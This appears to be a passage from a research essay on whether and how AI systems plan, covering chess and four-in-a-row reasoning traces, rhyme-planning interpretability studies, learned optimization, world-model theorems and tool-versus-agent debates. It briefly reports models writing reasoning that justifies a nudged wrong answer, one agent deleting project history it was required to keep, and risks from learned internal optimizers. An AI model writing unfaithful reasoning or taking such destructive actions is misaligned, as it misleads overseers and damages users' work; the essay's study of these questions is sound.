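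Starting at the lowest effort setting, and retrying at the highest only if a checker rejected the result, worked better than always using the highest. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Part of that gain must come from having two attempts, and the method needs a reliable checker, which much real work lacks.

Longer thinking also delays answers. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), raising effort from low to medium or high did not detectably improve one set of decisions about when to stop. But the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. With a ten-second deadline, the extra thinking would have made the results worse.

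### Search trees in reasoning text

A language model working through a maths problem is deliberating, but it may not be planning, since it may only be deriving one result from another. Board games offer a clearer test because a player who plans on paper has to name moves and replies. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that a strong move proves little by itself. They classified 84 recent chess studies and found that few had examined explicit planning.

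In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another, the game van Opheusden and colleagues used to measure people's planning. Full reasoning was available for only 14 entries: DeepSeek-R1, three versions of DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, two versions of Kimi K2, Llama 3.3, three Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-120B at two effort settings. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 also played, but their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

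Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 reasoning texts into search trees. Each tree recorded the moves that the model being studied had considered, the replies it expected, and so on. A person also made trees by hand for 140 of the texts. Three-quarters of GPT-5's trees for those texts matched the handmade ones exactly, and most of the others differed only slightly.

The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. A typical text therefore included a move and perhaps one reply. The figure for people in this game is 4 to 6 plies, but it isn't directly comparable because it comes from a model fitted to people's moves.

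The language models that considered more first moves won more games. When Chen and colleagues controlled for this, depth no longer predicted winning (p = 0.82), but they tested so few models that they could have missed a modest effect.

They then tested whether the look-ahead the models wrote affected their choice of moves. One formula scored each candidate move by the position immediately after it, while a second also carried back the values of positions deeper in the tree. The first formula predicted every model's moves better. When the two disagreed, the first alone was right 1,236 times and the second alone 512 times.

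To test whether reasoning affected the choice of move, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns, while deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%. The reasoning therefore influenced the choice. But when the researchers restored only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate effect, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper look-ahead as well lowered this only to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

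This is strong evidence that these models made little direct use of the deeper lines they wrote, but weaker evidence that they didn't look ahead. A restored paragraph might call a move winning because of a line in a deleted one, and the network could also look ahead internally without writing anything down. Not looking far ahead may even be sensible if a model often loses track of the imagined board after a few moves, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

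They conclude that human skill in this game comes mainly from deeper search, but the human evidence is more mixed. In van Opheusden and colleagues' training experiment, people improved more by overlooking fewer features than by planning more deeply. The language models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats also won more. Both people and models seem to benefit greatly from noticing what is already on the board.

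Newer models have since overtaken all those in the study. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with them, so it is unclear whether they use their look-ahead better. Outsiders can't easily check this when developers release only summaries.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes poetry without written reasoning. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The network's activations already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model tended to end with another rhyme, such as "habit", and worded the rest of the line to fit. In 25 other poems, they inserted activations for "rabbit" or "green", and the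 line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

This looks like planning because the model chose the ending first and then found words that led to it. But the study covered a few examples from one model that outsiders can't examine. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 23 open models in *What's the plan?*. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added this difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. The models switched to the other rhyme and often changed the words before it too.

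Maar and colleagues also took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and hid the first line. The models filled the gap with the original rhyme more often than they would have by chance, so the rest of the line must have contained clues to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give reason to doubt that most models store a plan at the line break. A model could rhyme without planning by using the last word of the first line only when the rhyme is due. Changing the activations at that word would still change the rhyme, so Ma and Rui tested the word and the line break separately. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But replacing the activations there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of cases. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B relied on the first line's last word throughout, so the probe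 had found information that they didn't use, as with the Sokoban network's path.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found simple planning in the Qwen3 family of models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before "accountant". Small models nearly always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter version usually wrote "an". Suppressing its activations for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

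In couplets, the larger Qwen3 models often settled on a rhyme early but rarely wrote the line to lead up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the models to a new rhyme, the words the models wrote before it made that rhyme no easier to reach. The apparent conflict with Maar and colleagues' results may come from the tests' different standards. A weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme could beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test but be too small to detect in Hanna and Ameisen's.

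Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning in models. A model learns to predict the next word of a text somebody else wrote, so it never has to continue from a bad word choice of its own. In reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own choices, which may favour planning. The models in these rhyming tests are far smaller than the best current ones, which may plan more.

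*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that early in a chain of thought, a model's activations may contain a rough idea of the final answer but no precise plan for reaching it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5.5, with no written reasoning, can answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of these answers may come from internal look-ahead, and others from recall or parallel calculations.

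### When the text and the computation differ

A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The Swedish officers did something similar when they compared several plans after privately making up their minds.

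A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the one. Its activations showed that it had instead estimated the sum and worked out the last digit in parallel, then combined the two results.

Reasoning text therefore has some of the same weaknesses as De Groot's transcripts of chess players. It can show which options came up, but it may leave out the recognition that suggested them and include analysis that made no difference. But researchers can edit reasoning text and run the model again, as Chen and colleagues did, which they can't do with a player's transcript.

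### New environments and open-ended work

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in interactive environments it has never seen. The model has to act to discover the rules and the goal, so it can't rely on a stored solution. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%.

Models improved quickly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released that September, reports a score of 99.9%. In it, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

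MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. OpenAI used an adapter that seems to let the model keep its reasoning between actions. Part of the improvement may come from this setup, because a model that loses its reasoning may have to work out the rules again after each move. Solving a level in few actions suggests that a model predicts the effects of its actions, since blind trial and error would take more. But the score doesn't measure how far ahead the model looks, and nobody has yet published an analysis like Chen and colleagues' for this test.

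Success on one set of unfamiliar puzzles doesn't guarantee success on another. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 125 spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging, such as moving a sofa around a corner. People solved 94.1% of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. The model scored slightly above its average on puzzles that require planning several steps ahead (76.0%) and lowest on those that unfold over time (52.0%). For the strongest models, most failures came from misreading the screen, which can make a model fail even when it plans carefully.

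The stronger models in this test spent a larger share of their reasoning on hard puzzles, though they didn't reason more overall. Open-weight models rarely corrected an early mistake in their reasoning and often made up evidence to support it. This resembles the Einstellung effect in chess players.

Ding and colleagues also trained a small model on 55,000 computed solutions to puzzles of the same kinds, with written reasoning turned off. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly higher than Kimi K3's, the best open model they had tested. Stored solutions can therefore replace some of the reasoning once a model has trained on similar puzzles.

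Open-ended tasks give a model less feedback than ARC-AGI-3, where it can see whether an action worked and when a level is complete. When a model drafts a report, nothing in the draft shows that a better one is possible. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also gives models more practice with problems like those in ARC-AGI-3.

Models can check their own work, but this doesn't fully replace outside feedback. On the software repairs, all eight models that Sun and colleagues tested checked their work more at high effort than at low effort, even on repairs they failed at both settings. In one command-line task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At its highest effort it checked more but failed, because it deleted part of a project's history that the test required it to keep. More search may help little if a model misjudges what it has produced, just as more search often failed to protect KataGo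 against the ring attack.

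## What human expertise predicts about highly capable AI

People who ask whether highly capable AI will need to plan may mean any of three things. The first is whether an AI system will look ahead at all, as a chess program does when it works out its opponent's replies. The second is whether it will look ahead to long-run outcomes in the world, such as a company's profits in five years. The third is whether it will pursue the same goals across situations, for instance by trying to raise those profits both when it writes code and when it answers customers.

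A system can do one of these without the others. AlphaZero looks ahead, but only to other positions on the board, and it has no objective beyond the current game. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines "agentic planning" as making and carrying out plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives. This definition includes AlphaZero but excludes thermostats, as well as programs that write a business plan on request but don't use it to choose their own actions. It doesn't require the objectives to be long-term or constant, or the system to plan all the time.

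The research on human experts is mainly evidence about whether a capable system will look ahead at all, because it measured when calculation improves a move or decision. It is partly evidence about long-run outcomes, because the planning fallacy and the record of political forecasters show how badly people predict events years away. It provides very little evidence about constant goals, because in almost every study the task supplied the goal. Fire commanders wanted to put out the fire, and chess players wanted to win. Whatever else they cared about came from evolution and upbringing, not from their training as experts.

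### Why new problems and long projects favour planning

Carlsmith thinks the strongest reason to expect AI systems that plan is that planning is useful. He thinks it helps most in complex, unfamiliar environments with few chances for trial and error, and that many valuable tasks, such as selling a new product or running a scientific experiment, fit this description. The human evidence supports him on unfamiliar problems. Engineers who design the first bridge of its kind can't build many versions to see which ones stand, so they have to predict how each design would perform.

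Long projects are hard to learn by practice, even for a system that can run many copies of itself. A thousand copies could each practise a one-minute task a thousand times, making a million attempts in under 17 hours. If the task is a project that takes ten years, the first result arrives after ten years, however many copies are working. A system that has to make good decisions before then needs some way to predict the outcome.

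But scarce feedback harms the internal model as well as the stored responses. Planning a long project works well only if the planner can build an accurate model from other evidence, as engineers do when they test single beams before building a bridge. Physics and engineering offer a lot of such evidence, but international politics offers much less.

### When training produces a system that searches

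Developers can add a search program to a network, as they did with AlphaZero, but training might also produce a network that searches internally without anyone intending it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when this is likely. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

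Their simplest argument compares two ways of spending effort. Training can tune a network's responses to each kind of situation, or it can build in the ability to search when a situation comes up. If there are *N* kinds of situation and each needs a completely different response, the total effort applied to each is

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*,

where *P* is the training effort available, *x* is the effort the network puts into searching when it runs, and *f*(*x*) is the training effort needed to build in that much search. Training has to divide its tuning among all *N* situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the one in front of it.

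Suppose each unit of search ability takes 100 units of training. With 10 kinds of situation, a unit of search takes 10 units of tuning away from each, so tuning is the better use of effort. The two are equal at 100 kinds, and at 10,000 a unit of search takes only 0.01 units of tuning away from each, so search is far better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that situations have nothing in common, since a response that a network learns in one position often works in similar ones.

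They also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a search procedure can be simpler than the solutions it finds. For example, a short program can find the way through any maze, while a list of every turn in a large maze is long. Other factors make learned search less likely. If training penalizes slow answers, it will favour responses worked out in advance, and search is less useful on narrow tasks. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

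In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. The experiments on Leela's network partly support this, since they show that it looks ahead internally in some positions. They haven't shown that it compares many branches, as a tree search does. Hubinger and colleagues also expected search to be more likely in systems that can save intermediate results. Language models that write out their reasoning can do this, although those in the four-in-a-row study rarely wrote down more than a move and a reply.

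In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that many people underestimate search because they picture a program listing whole plans and rejecting the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead solves an easier problem that ignores most of the constraints, and uses the answer to narrow down the full problem. If their day is full, they first look for a free hour, then choose a shop near wherever they will be, then check that they can get the frozen food home.

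Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that can take a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving each one. He expects training to favour such a process because it can call itself to solve smaller problems. For example, a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same method on the smaller problem of getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Many shortcuts also depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. A busy person planning a shopping trip or a dentist's appointment should look for a free hour first in either case.

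In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov accepted much of this but rejected the claim that training favours compact programs. If it did, he argued, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, whereas in practice performance fell sharply after they had roughly halved it. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network that can lose half its parameters already has a lot of slack. They didn't settle the matter. Thane Ruthenis argued that new problems keep arising that nobody could have memorized answers to, so a system selected for succeeding at them needs some general way of solving problems. This argument doesn't depend on compactness.

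### What the world-model theorems prove

Planning requires an internal model, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that capable agents must have one. The paper considers an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would succeed 90% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

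They prove that anyone can work out how such an agent's environment behaves by watching its choices. Suppose a robot's grip holds 70% of the time. We ask the robot to choose between two goals, one where its grip must hold at most *k* times in 100 attempts and one where it must hold more than *k* times. A competent robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90. It will switch when *k* is near 70, which tells us that the grip holds about 70% of the time, so the robot's choices must already contain that information.

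If *p* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the error in the probability recovered this way is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An agent that achieves goals of 51 steps as well as possible must have a model that estimates the probability of an event with a 50% chance to within 0.10. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the error can be as large as 0.14. For an event with a 1% chance, the error can be as large as 0.02 even for the best agent, so its model could give the event a probability of zero. A capable agent could therefore still have a poor model of rare events.

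Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals must all be met by its next action doesn't need a model of this kind. Even if the agent always chose perfectly, an observer couldn't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices.

The main theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see everything relevant, and the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments that an agent can only partly observe. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

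However, an agent can have a model of its environment without using it to plan. A patient reader could reconstruct much of a country's road map from a book that lists the best route between every pair of towns, but a driver who looks up a route in that book isn't planning. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem is compatible with an agent that stores the results of all its planning.

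Such a book soon becomes too long as goals get more varied. With 20 places, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten stops. An agent could save space by storing directions to each place and following them in order. But to choose between two long sequences, it must also estimate which is more likely to succeed, either by working through them or by using a good learned shortcut. The theorems make planning more plausible in very general agents because they show that such agents already have the knowledge planning requires.

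*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that this knowledge can be selective, because a model only has to capture what matters for its purpose. Richens and colleagues also infer from their result that an agent can't be reliably good at long tasks in a field whose workings it can't learn. If nobody can learn to predict politics ten years ahead, a more intelligent planner won't be able to either.

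### How far stored responses and narrow services could go

Developers may be able to train AI on so many tasks that few remain unfamiliar. In Hex, extra training replaced most of the search a program needed, and chess networks already play well without a search program. If training can also replace search in office jobs and scientific research, a task that would be new to any person could be routine for an AI system.

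Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need planning, and specialized systems may need less of it than general ones. He also thinks people have often been wrong to argue that AI must need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, when he wrote, it was unclear whether the systems that handled complex code or the strategy game StarCraft used high-level planning, though one might have expected both tasks to require it. That is a good reason not to infer too much from grandmasters, but it isn't evidence that those systems didn't plan. Researchers have since found plans inside networks that nobody had designed to make them.

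Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes how very capable AI could consist of many services instead of one general agent. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service might know a great deal about the world and still have no aim beyond translating the text it is given. Some services would develop others, so the collection could take on new kinds of work without any single system having broad, lasting goals.

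Drexler includes design and planning among these services, so his argument is about lasting goals, not whether the services look ahead. A service that designs a bridge, for example, may predict how the steel will age over a century, then stop when it delivers the design.

Even narrow services can together form a planner. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants to automate its chief executive's job. One system proposes plans, a second predicts what each would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system pursues the company's long-term earnings, although no single part does.

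### Whether agents outcompete tools

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act. One economic reason is that human supervision limits speed. If a supervisor accounts for half the time in each trading decision, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the overall speed. Removing the supervisor would remove that limit. In chess tournaments for teams of people and programs, people contributed a great deal at first. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

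The other reason is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to do. It can pick the examples it would learn most from, or spend longer on the hard parts of a problem. Gwern adds that an agent can choose not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares the best possible systems and leaves out the costs of training an agent, supervising it and repairing its mistakes.

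Gwern uses "agent" so broadly that a network takes an action when it focuses on one part of an image, even though it doesn't predict the consequences of different choices. Many of Gwern's examples are of this kind, so they support giving AI systems more choices but don't support the conclusion that these systems will plan over years.

Drexler accepts that people will hand over decisions to AI when speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles. He expects them to keep strategic decisions, which usually allow time for thought. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from. Other critics of Gwern's argument expect companies to build agents, but think most of the intelligence will come from large models trained to predict, with the ability to act added on top. They also point out that autonomous trading programs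 operate under tight limits.

So far, the economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models act as agents because users want it. The models that repaired software and worked at the command line in the tests described earlier were already acting as agents. But people had set those tasks and limited their scope, as Drexler would expect, so the tests don't show whether companies will also let models choose their own goals.

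### Whether goals carry over between situations

Shard theory, a hypothesis about how people come to value things, suggests that a system rewarded for planning during training may acquire many separate tendencies rather than one goal that it pursues everywhere. Suppose a baby drinks juice, and the sugar triggers a reward in its brain. The reward strengthens whatever led up to the drink, which at first is reaching for juice that is in view. Once the baby has a model of the room, it also learns to turn round for juice behind it. These learned tendencies form a "shard", which affects the baby's choices most in situations like those where it got the reward.

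Supporters of the theory use it to explain why most people would ruin expensive shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. They argue that people have been rewarded for helping children mostly face to face, so they are most inclined to help in that setting. An AI system trained by rewards might likewise be helpful in one setting and follow different aims in another.

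Shard theory includes a planner, though it is sometimes offered as an alternative to goal-directed planning. Its shards compete to influence which plan a person adopts, and the person uses a model of the world to predict where each plan would lead. If the theory is right, an AI system could plan far ahead and still pursue different things in different contexts.

The theory's supporters call its account of how a baby's brain develops speculative. Critics object that, according to twin studies, genes account for about half of the differences in personality, which leaves less for rewards to explain. Supporters reply that genes may influence how people learn without specifying what they value. Another objection is that tendencies that keep conflicting might settle into broader goals as a system becomes more capable. Evidence from one baby's liking for juice, even if correct, can't establish whether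 that would happen in an AI system.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have coherent goals, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" misleads people. Animals have drives, such as self-preservation, that stay the same across situations, while current AI systems have narrow targets and do nothing until someone asks. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, likewise warns that people's intuitions about intelligence have been shaped by the fact that every intelligence they knew before AI came from evolution. Boudry's observation fairly describes a chatbot between questions, but it is less informative about an agent halfway through a month-long project, which has to keep some aim throughout.

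### How people and AI systems differ

Human experts get far less practice than AI systems can. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would finish about 182,500 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days, about 27 times as many. Drexler adds that each person learns from their own experience, one event at a time, and passes on what they learn slowly, by teaching. AI systems can learn from the combined experience of many copies, and developers can transfer what one has learned by copying its software.

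People also have to do most of their planning with a small short-term memory and slow, mostly step-by-step thought. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with computer chips that run at two billion cycles a second. The chips' rate is about ten million times higher, but this doesn't mean a computer thinks ten million times faster, since a large network needs billions of operations to produce one word.

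| How AI differs from people | Effect on the need for planning | Effect on planning itself |
|---|---|---|
| Far more practice, shared between copies | Lower for tasks that recur | Better internal models |
| Larger and more reliable working memory | Little | Fewer errors along a line of thought |
| Faster computation | Little | Less delay |
| Many searches at once | Little | More alternatives in the same time |
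| One trained model serves many users | Lower, since the training cost is spread over more uses | Little |

If a program has to examine 30 moves in every position, a computer 1,000 times faster lets it look only about two plies further ahead. If good intuition reduces the choice to three moves, the same computer adds about six plies. The better a system is at choosing what to examine, the more it gains from speed, so faster hardware doesn't make recognition obsolete.

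Running many searches at once also has limits. It helps when the alternatives are independent, as when ten copies each examine a different opening move. It doesn't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous result, or make a clinical trial finish sooner. It also doesn't correct a bad model, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed.

Because of these differences, human experts are an unreliable guide to how much AI should plan, and following them could mean too little planning or too much. Experts trust their first idea partly because looking ahead takes them so much effort. An AI system that can look ahead more easily should sometimes keep planning when a person should stop. But people often plan because they have little relevant experience, and an AI system may have plenty. We should expect capable AI to plan less than people do on tasks that recur often,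 and more on new tasks for which it has a good model.

### A task seen a million times and a task seen once

How much planning helps depends strongly on how often a task is repeated. Suppose an AI system's first idea for a task scores 60 points out of 100. Planning raises the score to 80 but uses 5 points' worth of computing, so the value of that computation is 20 − 5 = 15. Developers could instead use 1,000 points' worth of computing to train the system for this task, including the planning needed to find good answers. Its stored response would then score 78 and take almost no computing.

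| Method | Net score, task seen once | Average net score, task seen a million times |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first idea | 60 | 60 |
| Plan each time | 75 | 75 |
| Train, then use the stored response | −922 | 77.999 |

The system should plan if the task comes up only once, but training is the best choice if it comes up at least 334 times. After training, planning could add only 2 points and would still subtract 5, so its net value falls from 15 to −3.

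Now suppose the system faces a million different tasks, once each. Training separately for each would use a billion points. If developers could build a general planner using a million points, that would be one point per task, and the average net score would be 74. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour search in this situation.

Real tasks usually fall in between, because even a familiar one has unusual cases. Suppose that in one case in a thousand, the stored response scores only 20, while planning would still score 80. Planning brings a net gain of 55 points in those cases, but if the system can't identify them, planning every time lowers its average by about 2.9 points. If the stored response in an unusual case would instead cause an accident that loses 10,000 points, planning every time raises the average by about 7. Airlines and hospitals therefore have reason to run checks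 that would be wasteful in a translation service.

A person who handles 10,000 cases in a career would encounter about ten of the unusual ones, far too few to justify special training. An AI system that handles a million would encounter about 1,000. If these all resemble one another, 1,000 is far more than enough to justify training, and the system can store a response for them too. If each is unusual in its own way, there is no response to store, and the system still has to detect that something is different and work out what to do.
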